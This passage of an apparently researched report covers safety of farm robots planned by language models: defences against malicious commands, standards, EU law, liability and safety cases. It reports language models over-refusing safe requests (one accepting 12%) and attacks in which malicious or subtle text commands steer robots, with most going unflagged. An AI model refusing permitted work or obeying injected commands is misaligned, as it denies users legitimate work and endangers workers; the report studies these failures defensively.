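| Subtle | 0% | 32% | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The mission score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for unfinished missions. It was 0.50 without an attack, so the defences almost cancelled the effect of openly harmful commands but recovered only part of the loss from subtle ones. In the laboratory, the defences raised the score from 0.36 to 0.50 for openly harmful commands and from 0.25 to 0.32 for subtle ones.

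GPT-4o still failed to flag about seven in ten malicious commands, which is a good reason to keep the obstacle stop separate from the model. The lidar check rejects a move towards a nearby wall whether or not the model has detected the attack. But a distance check can't detect when someone has sent the sprayer to a healthy row inside the field. To prevent that, the farmer could approve a treatment map in advance, and the pump controller could block spraying outside the approved areas.

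The attacks in both this study and the RoboGuard tests were text commands, so the results don't show how well either system would handle written text in the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard keeps the user's words from reaching its rule-writing model, but that model still depends on a map built from sensor data. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would lead to safety failures.

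### Does a strict guard make the model useless?

A robot that refuses every request is safe but useless, and language models can come close to refusing everything when they judge safety alone. Obi and colleagues gave five systems about 230 safe, unsafe and ambiguous household requests. SELP, like RoboGuard, checks plans against formal rules.

| System | Safe requests accepted | Unsafe requests accepted |
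|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o alone accepted barely half of the safe requests. SafeGate also uses GPT-4o, but only to list possible hazards and match them to human-written templates. It then applies fixed rules to accept the request, reject it or ask a question. Using these rules for the final decision, instead of the language model, made the system much more useful without letting any unsafe request through.

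The comparison probably favours SafeGate, because the same researchers designed both SafeGate and the test. RoboGuard did far better in its own tests, blocking nearly all the harmful plans and allowing every safe task. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, so some of its apparent usefulness may come from going ahead when it should have asked.

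Yang and colleagues' results suggest that wrong rules reduce task completion more than strict ones do. The robot completed 88% of the object-handling tasks with unchecked formulas and 98% after experts corrected the formulas. In a simpler test with four rooms, the figures were 76% and 98%. However, the researchers chose tasks that were possible under the rules, whereas a farmer may want the robot to treat a tree that stands inside the geofence margin.

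The amount of land lost to such a margin depends on the robot's speed near the edge and its position error. In a square field of one hectare, a 2.3-metre margin puts 9% of the land out of reach. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second near the edge and has a position error of 2 cm instead of 30 cm, a margin of about 20 cm gives the same level of risk and takes up less than 1% of the field. This assumes that the robot stops as soon as it loses the RTK correction.

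## Standards and law for driverless farm machines

A company that sells a farm robot in the European Union has to meet the general health and safety requirements that EU law sets for machinery. Most of the technical detail comes from European harmonised standards, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show in some other way that the machine is safe.

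### What ISO 18497 covers

ISO 18497 is the main international standard for farm machines that work partly or entirely on their own. The 2024 edition has four parts:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Design principles and vocabulary |
| 2 | Systems that protect against hitting obstacles |
| 3 | Zones in which a machine may work autonomously |
| 4 | Methods for verifying and validating the design |

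The standard classifies automation by a machine's functions and modes. The six levels used for self-driving cars were deliberately left out, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025).

The rules on obstacles use two zones around the machine. According to Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, the machine gives an audible or visible alarm when something enters the outer warning zone and goes into a safe state when something enters the inner hazard zone. The machine must also stay inside its working area. Part 4 defines a test obstacle that represents a seated person.

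The results of obstacle and boundary tests do not depend on how the machine chose its route, so a robot can pass every one of them and still photograph the wrong trees or spray one tree twice.

### How reliable the stop has to be

ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems on tractors and farm machines. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and how likely they are to avoid the harm. These ratings determine the performance level required of the safety function, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level determines whether the function needs duplicate hardware, how many of its own faults it must detect, and how strictly engineers must develop its software.

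ISO 13849, the general standard for machine control systems, uses the same five letters and a simpler scheme with only two ratings per question. For a machine heavy enough to kill or maim, it gives these levels for the function that stops the machine for a person:

| How often people are in the path | Can they get out of the way? | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Yes, under some conditions | c |
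| Seldom | Hardly | d |
| Often | Yes, under some conditions | d |
| Often | Hardly | e |

A slow tractor might need only level c in a wheat field that people rarely enter and where they could step aside. The same tractor needs level e in an orchard at harvest, because pickers are in the rows all day and someone on a ladder or lying on the ground can hardly get away. A robot too light to cause lasting injury would need level c at most. ISO 25119 has more steps on each scale, but it also requires level e when all three ratings are at their worst.

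In ISO 13849, performance level e means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation. That figure covers random hardware failures, but not a working camera's inability to detect a picker behind leaves, which duplicate hardware doesn't fix.

Car manufacturers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example when a sensor can't cope with the conditions. Machinery had no equivalent in April 2024, according to *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula and colleagues, 2024), which was part of an effort to adapt the idea to driverless forestry vehicles. The gap also matters for language models, because when a model misinterprets "nearby trees", there is no fault for a self-test to detect.

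### Software that nobody programmed line by line

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that the German project ExamAI found machinery standards could hardly cover safety functions that use machine learning. The standards harmonised with EU machinery law at that time covered conventional programming but not machine learning. A manufacturer therefore had almost no way to show that a learned safety function complied, even one that would have made the machine safer.

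Adler and Klaes explain why adding a chapter on machine learning to safety standards would not be enough. The standards typically assign each function an integrity level and list development techniques for that level, such as particular kinds of review or test. But they do not quantify how effective each technique is against software faults, so nobody can check whether a new technique for neural networks is as good as an old one for ordinary code.

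They also compare error rates. At the strictest of the four integrity levels, a safety function may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Learned classifiers typically get one in 10 to one in 1,000 cases wrong. The comparison is somewhat too strict for farm machines, because performance level e corresponds to the second-strictest level, which allows up to one failure in 1,000. The best classifiers come close to that limit, but the worst exceed it by a factor of 100.

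Adler and Klaes recommend replacing the fixed lists with an assurance case, a structured argument made for each system. They found that agriculture had almost completely neglected this method outside research.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. Its strictest category covers AI that makes decisions within the function. Lower categories cover AI that engineers use only during development, AI that influences the function indirectly, and AI separate enough to have no influence on it. The report also addresses whether existing safety standards can cover the technology itself. Large neural networks fit those standards badly.

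The category a planning model falls into can depend on the rest of the design. For example, if the obstacle stop works only below 2 metres per second, a language model that can command 3 metres per second affects whether the stop works, unless a separate controller caps the speed at 2. Huang and colleagues' model, which helped write a safety rule that engineers then had to verify, would count as a development tool.

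A technical report is advisory. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to add requirements.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new machinery law replaces a 2006 directive that did not mention autonomous machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Piovaccari and colleagues give 14 January, which was the start date until an official correction.

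The consolidated text of the EU machinery law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes agricultural tractors covered by a separate 2013 regulation but includes machinery mounted on them. A driverless tractor can therefore fall under one law and its sprayer under another. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that the 2013 regulation does not address autonomous vehicles. Purpose-built field robots generally come under the machinery law.

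Research robots are exempt only if their makers designed them specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine for their own use. A European university that built a robot and ran it in a farmer's orchard would probably have to comply, because an orchard is unlikely to count as a laboratory.

Several requirements address problems from earlier sections. The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference, which could include false commands to a language model. Foreseeable human errors, such as the one behind the 300-foot row in a 285-foot field, must not lead to hazardous situations. Manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, if a tractor keeps stopping for no reason, its manufacturer could reasonably predict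 that some farmers will try to disconnect its sensors.

The regulation sets stricter rules for autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". They must not act outside their defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. Where relevant, such machines should communicate what they are going to do and why, in terms an operator can understand. A language model could help with these explanations, provided they match what the machine will do.

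The regulation also introduces the role of supervisor, a person who monitors a machine in autonomous mode. According to the European farm machinery association CEMA, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it remotely. The Merced orchard robot's offline design could create a legal problem unless the robot had a separate radio link to a supervisor.

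### When an outside body has to check the machine

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. For some categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. It can examine a sample machine, approve the company's quality system or check each machine.

One of these categories is machinery with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The outside assessment covers only those systems, not the whole machine. The regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving", and the wording can be read in two ways.

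On the narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it keeps learning after the sale, so a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze would not qualify. Other parts of the regulation support this reading by mentioning a machine's "learning phase" and hazards that arise from its intended evolution. On the broad reading, any behaviour that came from training counts, so a frozen network would need outside assessment too. Piovaccari and colleagues seem to favour the broad reading, since they place autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems in this category without treating frozen networks separately.

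Under the narrow reading, the assessment required for a frozen network that detects people depends on whether it is sold separately, even though the risk to a picker is the same. If a supplier sells the network separately as a protective device, it falls into another listed category, and a notified body must assess it unless the supplier follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If a robot manufacturer builds the same network into its own machine, the network is not a separate product, and the manufacturer can apparently assess the whole machine itself.

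### Does a language model that only plans count?

The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure to remove or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Whether a planning model performs a safety function depends on what the designers rely on it to do.

The case against is fairly strong for a robot like the one at Merced, whose language model only writes the plan. If independent brakes and a geofence protect people, the plan is not a protective measure. A bad plan might send the robot towards a worker, but the brakes are meant to stop it whatever the cause. The model's weights also stay the same while the robot works, so on the narrow reading the model isn't self-evolving.

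But if the manufacturer's risk assessment assumes that the model will keep the robot out of rows where people are working, the model's plan fits the definition of a safety function, because the plan reduces a risk and a mistake in it increases that risk. RoboGuard is an even clearer example because its language model writes the safety rules that the robot must obey. If "self-evolving" is read broadly, both systems would need assessment by a notified body.

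The definition depends on what a component does, not the technology it uses, so both conclusions can be right for different robots. A manufacturer who wants to avoid an outside assessment therefore has a commercial reason to give the language model no protective role, which is also the safer design. The danger is that a company says in its paperwork that the language model has no protective role but still relies on it for protection, for example because the obstacle detector is known to miss people among leaves.

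### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Until July 2026, a robot with a high-risk AI system was subject to both the machinery law and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, changed this. The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation.

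The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the machinery regulation to the AI Act's list of products whose own laws will contain the AI requirements. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the test for whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission must add the remaining requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

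The machinery regulation starts to apply about 18 months before the deadline for its new AI requirements. During that time, its existing rules on control systems and self-evolving behaviour will have to cover AI. Manufacturers may also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which affects planning models. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance no longer counts as one, but an AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" still does, whatever its purpose. The text does not specify whether to judge the failure with or without the other safeguards. A manufacturer could argue that a planner's failure endangers nobody as long as the independent braking system works. A regulator could reply that the braking system sometimes fails to detect people, so a planner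 that sends the robot into an occupied row does endanger them.

A safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to also requires an outside assessment. The planner's classification therefore depends partly on whether "self-evolving" is read broadly or narrowly. If the manufacturer may assess the whole robot itself, the planner isn't high-risk, and the new AI requirements won't apply to it.

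### California, Japan and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for driverless farm machines. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and federal farm rules cover matters such as rollover protection and guards on moving parts.

Section 3441 of California's workplace safety regulations requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls whenever it moves under its own power. If the machine is following a furrow at up to 2 miles per hour, the operator may instead walk alongside, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of the path and of nearby workers.

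In 2022 the state's standards board refused a request from the tractor manufacturer Monarch to allow driverless tractors. Work on revising the rule has continued since. Deere's orchard sprayer travels at 2.5 miles per hour, so the 2-mile-per-hour limit would exclude it even if it followed a furrow.

California's rule is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check where the operator is. It also treats all driverless machines alike, however good their detectors are. A rule that allowed driverless machines would need other evidence of safety, such as a standard test.

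Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) tests tractors and rice transplanters that work without anyone on board while an operator supervises from in or near the field. Piovaccari and colleagues describe the procedure. Inspectors examine the equipment, try its manual mode and check that its indicators show whether autonomous mode is on. They place three obstacles in front of the tractor and three behind it, and the tractor has to detect them, stop without touching them and warn people nearby. Inspectors also check what happens when the remote control loses its connection, and run the machine autonomously in a rectangular field of at least 1,000 square metres.

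The tests differ by machine. A rice transplanter must pass a test showing that it won't drive over the ridge around its paddy field, but its test for detecting people is optional. For tractors, the main test includes detecting people during work, but the test for detecting someone nearby at startup is optional. Making the startup test optional seems strange, because a person who has just cleared a blockage or attached a tool may still be standing next to the tractor when it starts.

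A French set of protocols, ARPA, is stricter in some respects. Besides the standard obstacle, it uses a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. Another test uses artificial fog and rain, and a third checks that the robot stays inside an irregular field with sharp corners. Piovaccari and colleagues consider both countries' protocols a good starting point, but there is still no internationally recognised certification for such machines.

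Northern Ireland follows the EU machinery regulation under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Omnibus amendment on machinery also applies there, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly document, but most of the rest of the Omnibus does not. Great Britain has its own machinery regulations, so a manufacturer may need to follow different rules in each place.

### A model that changes after the sale

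Most of these texts assume that a manufacturer knows what its machine will do, can test it before sale, and controls later changes. Under the machinery regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. It must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep a record of each safety software version for five years after its upload.

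A language model rented from another company fits this poorly. The robot manufacturer usually has neither the weights nor the training data, and a fixed set of tests can cover only a tiny share of the sentences a farmer might type. The supplier may also replace the model, and the machine could then fail a safety test it used to pass, as happened with one request in *One For All* after a change of model and other revisions.

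The regulation covers digital changes, but the threshold is high. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or strength, or new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system. An update that makes the planner send the robot into occupied rows more often increases the risk, but it is not a substantial modification if the existing obstacle stop is still adequate.

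Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine in the course of their work takes on a manufacturer's duties. A farmer who connected a language model to the steering of a robot he had bought, and then had to add a new obstacle stop, could become legally responsible for the safety of the modified machine.

Updates that the manufacturer has planned for are not substantial modifications, but the original risk assessment has to cover the hazards that could foreseeably arise from them. This is close to impossible for a model that somebody else will train next year, unless the other safeguards work regardless of what the model does. The manufacturer can also insist on a fixed version of the model or run an open model on the robot, and in either case repeat its tests before each change.

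The AI Act requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This duty would help, but it is in Article 25, which no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Omnibus does not include it among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. Suppliers of general-purpose models still have to give basic documentation to companies that build on their models. Anything more, such as advance notice of a change, will probably depend on the contract, and a small robot company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

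### Who is liable

By signing the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance with the machinery regulation. It can't pass that responsibility on to the company that supplied the language model. Compensation is a separate matter that depends mainly on product liability and negligence law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If a defective language model makes a robot unsafe, both the robot manufacturer and the model's supplier can be liable. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and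 the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove.

This helps a picker injured by a robot more than a farmer whose crop it has ruined. The directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which would normally include a commercial orchard. A farmer whose trees got a double dose would have to rely on his contract with the seller or on national law. If he had typed an ambiguous request, the two sides would probably disagree about whether the product was defective.

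A farmer can also be liable to others, for example if he disconnects a robot's sensors or sends it into a row where he knows people are working. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, under which an injured person can generally sue the manufacturer over a defective product or the farmer for negligence.

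The lack of suitable standards increases manufacturers' legal risk, because courts have no agreed benchmark for judging whether a planner is safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take the state of science and technology into account. For a robot with a language model, this now includes published evidence that models fail to follow rules in their prompts. A manufacturer that relied on a prompt alone to keep a robot away from people would find that decision hard to defend.

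## Testing and the safety case

A manufacturer with no suitable standard to follow must make its own argument, called a safety case, that its robot is safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence such as test results.

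Each step also rests on assumptions. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera detects workers only if enough body heat gets through their clothes. A manufacturer that relies on such a camera may have to restrict what people wear near the machine.

### Where the robot may work

The "given environment" is the robot's operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which it is meant to work. The idea comes from driverless cars. Felske and colleagues, two of whom work for a subsidiary of the harvester manufacturer CLAAS, adapted it to farming.

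Their description has four categories: scenery (such as slope, soil and crop), environment (weather, light, dust and network coverage), dynamic objects (people, animals and vehicles) and process. The researchers added process because farm work changes the field. A crop may be 70 cm high before a cutter bar passes and 20 cm afterwards, so the same spot can be outside the domain in the morning and inside it by noon.

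The domain includes only what the list mentions. Each item covers every variety unless engineers narrow it, so "fields" means all fields, while "fields with slopes of up to 10%" excludes steeper ones.

To find gaps in the list of limits, engineers invent scenarios and compare them with it. Felske and colleagues build each scenario from seven layers: the ground, fixed structures, temporary changes, objects, weather and light, digital information, and the farm process. If a scenario crosses a limit or reveals a missing one, the engineers change the list or the scenario. They continue until no new scenario forces a change.

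Their worked example is a driverless tractor that cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, except in rain, snow or hail. It is only required to detect people. A scenario in the foothills of the Alps led to a 10% slope limit, and one with a pedestrian on a snow-covered field led to a ban on snow and frozen ground. A foggy field in Denmark added a minimum visibility of 50 metres. The researchers also reduced the area from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every condition in Europe would be too complex. The Alpine scenario included a cow at the edge of the field, but the researchers describe no change in response.

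In another scenario, a very tall person stands half hidden behind crop residue. The hypothetical detector might mistake the person for a tree, so the researchers excluded people 2 metres tall or more from the domain. The exclusion records a real weakness but doesn't protect tall people, who can still walk into the field. A detector that classifies a person as a tree can't warn the tractor that it has left its domain.

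They handled people better in their second example, a wheat harvest. The first version allowed people in the field only inside vehicles. After a scenario in which someone walks a dog across the field, they accepted that nobody can reliably keep people out, and added people to the domain. The domain should also include anything else that the farmer can't prevent and the robot can't recognise.

Both examples are deliberately simplified, and nobody has tested them in a field. The stopping rule also depends on the engineers' imagination, since they stop when they can't think of another scenario that would change the list.

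### Noticing that the limits no longer hold

A list on paper stops a robot only if something checks it during the work. Some limits are easy to measure and others are not, as these examples for an orchard robot show:

| Limit | Possible check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slope up to 10% | Height map before departure, inertial unit on the way | The inertial unit reacts only once the robot is on the slope |
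| Visibility of at least 50 metres | Detect a marker post at a known distance | No post is in view |
| RTK correction available | Receiver status | The receiver understates its error |
| Trees in the same state of leaf as in the tests | Date, or a recent comparison picture | An early spring |
| Nobody on a ladder in the row | Farmer closes the row in the software | Farmer forgets |

The robot should react before it reaches a limit. A 10% descent is permitted, but with the brakes assumed earlier, it roughly doubles the braking distance. The robot could therefore hit someone if engineers calculated the obstacle stop for level ground.

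Felske and colleagues also recommend testing beyond the limits. A tester could cover the receiver's antenna or raise dust until visibility drops, and check that the robot stops safely.

A robot that takes typed requests also needs a limit on which requests it accepts, which the four categories don't cover. If the list includes "requests in English", it includes every sentence a farmer might type. Restricting the robot to a few tested forms, such as "photograph rows 3 to 8", would make the domain much easier to test, but it would also remove some of the convenience that made a language model attractive.

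### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York wrote AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages, which engineers may repeat several times. The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use, so it is well suited to a detector that stops an orchard robot when it sees a person.

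In stage 1, engineers decide what the rest of the system needs from the component. The detector, for example, might need to find any person within the robot's stopping distance. It may need to do less if a bumper or another conventional device provides a backup, or if there is a human supervisor. With a supervisor, though, engineers have to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

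Stage 2 turns this need into measurable requirements. In the York researchers' example for a car, the box that the software draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Other examples are finding people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and recognising them in any pose. An accuracy of 0.93 would be far too low for an orchard robot with no other protection, so the number has to follow from stage 1.

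Stage 3 deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures of pedestrians taken from car height would not be relevant for a robot with a camera at shin height. The York researchers illustrate poor balance with a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. An orchard dataset with thousands of images of pickers standing and a handful of pickers lying down would be similarly unbalanced. Engineers need three separate datasets, one to train the model, one to test it during development and one to verify it at the end.

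Engineers then create and test the model in stage 4. In stage 5, they use the data they kept back to verify the model against the requirements. In stage 6, they integrate it into the machine and test it there. Some requirements can only be tested at this point. For example, the time from picture to braking depends on the robot's computer as well as the model.

A rented language model that plans missions fits some of these stages but not others:

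| Stage | Can the robot manufacturer complete it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Yes. The manufacturer decides what the robot relies on the model for |
| 2. Requirements | Partly. "Every destination is inside the field" is measurable, "the plan matches what the farmer meant" hardly is |
| 3. Data | No. The manufacturer neither chose the training data nor can inspect it |
| 4. Learning | No. The supplier made all the decisions |
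| 5. Verification | Partly. Tests cover a tiny share of possible requests, and published test questions may have been in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Yes, for one fixed version of the model and its prompt |

Training an open model further on farm requests would let the manufacturer control that last round of data, but not what the model had learnt before. The gaps in stages 3 and 4 matter most for rare events. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, which is a serious problem for accidents that rarely appear in the data.

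A supplier could in principle fill the gaps. Adler and Klaes describe modular safety cases, in which the supplier guarantees a specific property of a component and the manufacturer builds on that guarantee. A manufacturer could use a guarantee that a sensor will report a person in the zone within 80 milliseconds, for example, but a supplier of general-purpose models is unlikely to guarantee that its model will never misunderstand a phrase such as "nearby trees".

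The manufacturer can avoid most of the problem in stage 1 by assigning no safety requirement to the language model. AMLAS then applies in full to the person detector, whose data and training the manufacturer can control.

### Robots among fruit pickers

The University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)* describes a project on the safety of robots that support people picking soft fruit. (An AGV is an automated guided vehicle.) The project ran from 2020 to 2022, with the University of Lincoln and the robot manufacturer Saga Robotics as partners, and produced guidelines for workspaces that farm robots share with people.

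Two hazards in this work are physical contact with pickers and exposure to UV-C light. Growers use UV-C against mildew, but it can injure eyes and skin. One of the project's papers estimates the probability that a robot injures someone during UV-C treatment. Like a sprayer's pump, the lamps have to go off when the robot stops, because a stationary robot may expose a picker for longer than one driving past.

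The main measure the Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems describes is "human-aware navigation", in which the robot takes nearby people into account when it moves. The centre was adding the project's measures to the software of Saga's commercial Thorvald robots. It also published a demonstration video of the robot in its "logistics" mode, which can show that a function worked once but not how often it fails.

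Hanheide and Parsons, who led the project at Lincoln, also contributed to a theoretical study of what happens to people working close to a robot when part of its safety system fails. The question is useful for any safety case, because an argument that depends on every component working is weak for a machine exposed to mud and vibration.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

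(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Five clean runs therefore can't rule out a robot that fails almost half the time.

The same formula applies to operating hours if the failure rate is constant. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours without a serious failure. At 2,000 hours a year, this would take one robot 15 years, or a fleet of 15 robots one year. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

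The robot also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets a claim of one failure per 10,000 hours on average would complete 30,000 hours without a failure only 5% of the time. One that fails a tenth as often would pass about 74% of the time.

Even then, the target is not very strict, since it would allow the fleet of fifteen robots three serious failures a year. Demonstrating performance level e, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, would require 30 million hours without such a failure. Engineers can calculate these rates for brakes and circuits from the failure rates of the parts, but no equivalent calculation exists for a language model's mistakes.

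This assumes that the hours represent the conditions in which the robot will work. If people are nearby for only 5% of the time, 30,000 hours without a serious failure include 1,500 with people around, and the limit for that situation is one serious failure per 500 hours.

### Repeating the same mission

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system succeeded in all 20 attempts at farmers' requests. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 14%. But the attempts were four requests repeated five times each, and a model that interprets a request correctly once will probably do so again. If repeats always had the same result, the evidence would amount to four trials, and the limit would be 53%.

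The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate it with

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of repeats per mission and ρ measures how similar the results of repeats are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). In the same study, all six failures with implicit wording came from two of the five missions, a pattern that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. With that value, the 20 attempts are worth about eight, and the limit is around 32%. An estimate from five missions is rough, but it indicates how much the repeats might overstate the evidence.

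A tester limited to 300 runs should use a different request for each, preferably drawn from many farms. Repeating a request is useful for checking whether it sometimes gets different plans.

Robots that run the same software can make the same mistakes. Fifteen of them in one orchard may all miss a person in the same patch of shade, so their operating hours are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of hours spread over fifteen orchards.

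### When the model changes

A new version of a language model may behave differently on any request, so evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. If a supplier released a new version every three months and a manufacturer wanted 30,000 hours of evidence for each, the manufacturer would need 60 robots working 500 hours each, and the testing would take the full three months.

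A system's version includes its prompt as well as its model. The HarvestBench results showed that a few lines about driving can change how a model treats animals, so an edited prompt needs new tests even if the model is the same.

Before releasing each update, the manufacturer can at least run the old and new versions on the same few hundred requests and examine every plan that differs. This would catch common changes for the worse but not rare ones, because 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

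Evidence about other parts of the robot stays valid longer. Brake tests, for example, still apply when the planner changes, as long as the new planner can't make the robot drive faster or carry more than it did in the tests.

### Four ways to test

No single kind of test can support the whole argument:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the robot reacts to thousands of dangerous situations, with nobody at risk | Effects that the simulator's designers left out, such as a new kind of mud |
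| Recorded data | How well software handles real dust, light and leaves, with identical input for each version | What would have happened after a wrong decision |
| Staged tests | How often the real machine stops for a known obstacle | How it reacts to obstacles that nobody thought of |
| Supervised field hours | How often people, faults and odd situations occur in normal work | Rates of very rare accidents |

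Developers who test robots in simulation also need evidence about the simulator itself. Hawkins and colleagues advise them to check that it represents the intended environment and to record its settings so that others can repeat the tests.

Staged tests are repeatable and can fit many trials into a short time. *Robot Arm* (2025), a test procedure from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), uses plastic strawberries in a greenhouse or polytunnel. It measures how precisely a picking robot distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe and how fast it picks, in increasingly difficult scenes. The procedure tests performance, not safety, but the same set-up could include a dummy hand that reaches into the plants.

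When a person presses the stop button during a supervised drive, nobody learns whether the robot would have stopped by itself. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data to check whether the detector had found the obstacle in time, which is fairer than counting every such stop as a failure or ignoring them all.

Published field tests are still far too short to support claims about how often serious accidents happen. PIVOT's five outdoor circuits with GPT-5 took about 5.4 hours in total. Even if nothing dangerous happened, that would show only that serious failures are unlikely to occur more often than once every 1.8 hours on average.

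### Accidents and operating hours

A developer also has to decide what "safe enough" means. Hawkins and colleagues suggest drawing on existing systems, safety standards and the views of experts and users. For a farm robot, the obvious existing system is a machine with a driver.

That comparison could set a rather low standard. Farm workers make up 1% of the British workforce but suffer 20% of workplace deaths, according to the University of York, so their risk of dying at work is about 25 times that of other workers. But this figure is per worker, not per hour of driving, and it includes deaths that don't involve vehicles. A robot that only takes pictures might also replace a person on foot, who endangers hardly anyone.

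A fair comparison needs accidents per hour for both kinds of machine, doing the same job in similar conditions. An accident rate can't be calculated without operating hours, and the acreage covered is a poor substitute. For a robot with a language model, the record should also include the model and prompt versions, near misses, stops by a supervisor, and hours spent near people. EU law will require some machines to log safety-related decisions, and those logs could provide part of this record if manufacturers published them.

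### An example: the scouting robot

One example is a light robot that photographs apple trees. It has no arm or sprayer, and a separate controller limits its speed to 1 metre per second. A language model writes the mission plan before the robot sets out. The top claim of its safety case is that the robot causes fewer than one serious injury in a million hours, in mapped orchards with slopes of up to 10%, in daylight and without fog or heavy rain.

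| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops for people in its path | Staged tests with adult and child dummies that stand, crouch, lie down or hide behind leaves | Real people may be harder to detect |
| It stays inside the orchard | Drives along the boundary, with deliberate loss of the RTK correction | The map may be wrong |
| It stops when conditions leave the stated domain | Tests beyond each limit, such as thick dust or a steep slope | Some conditions have no sensor |
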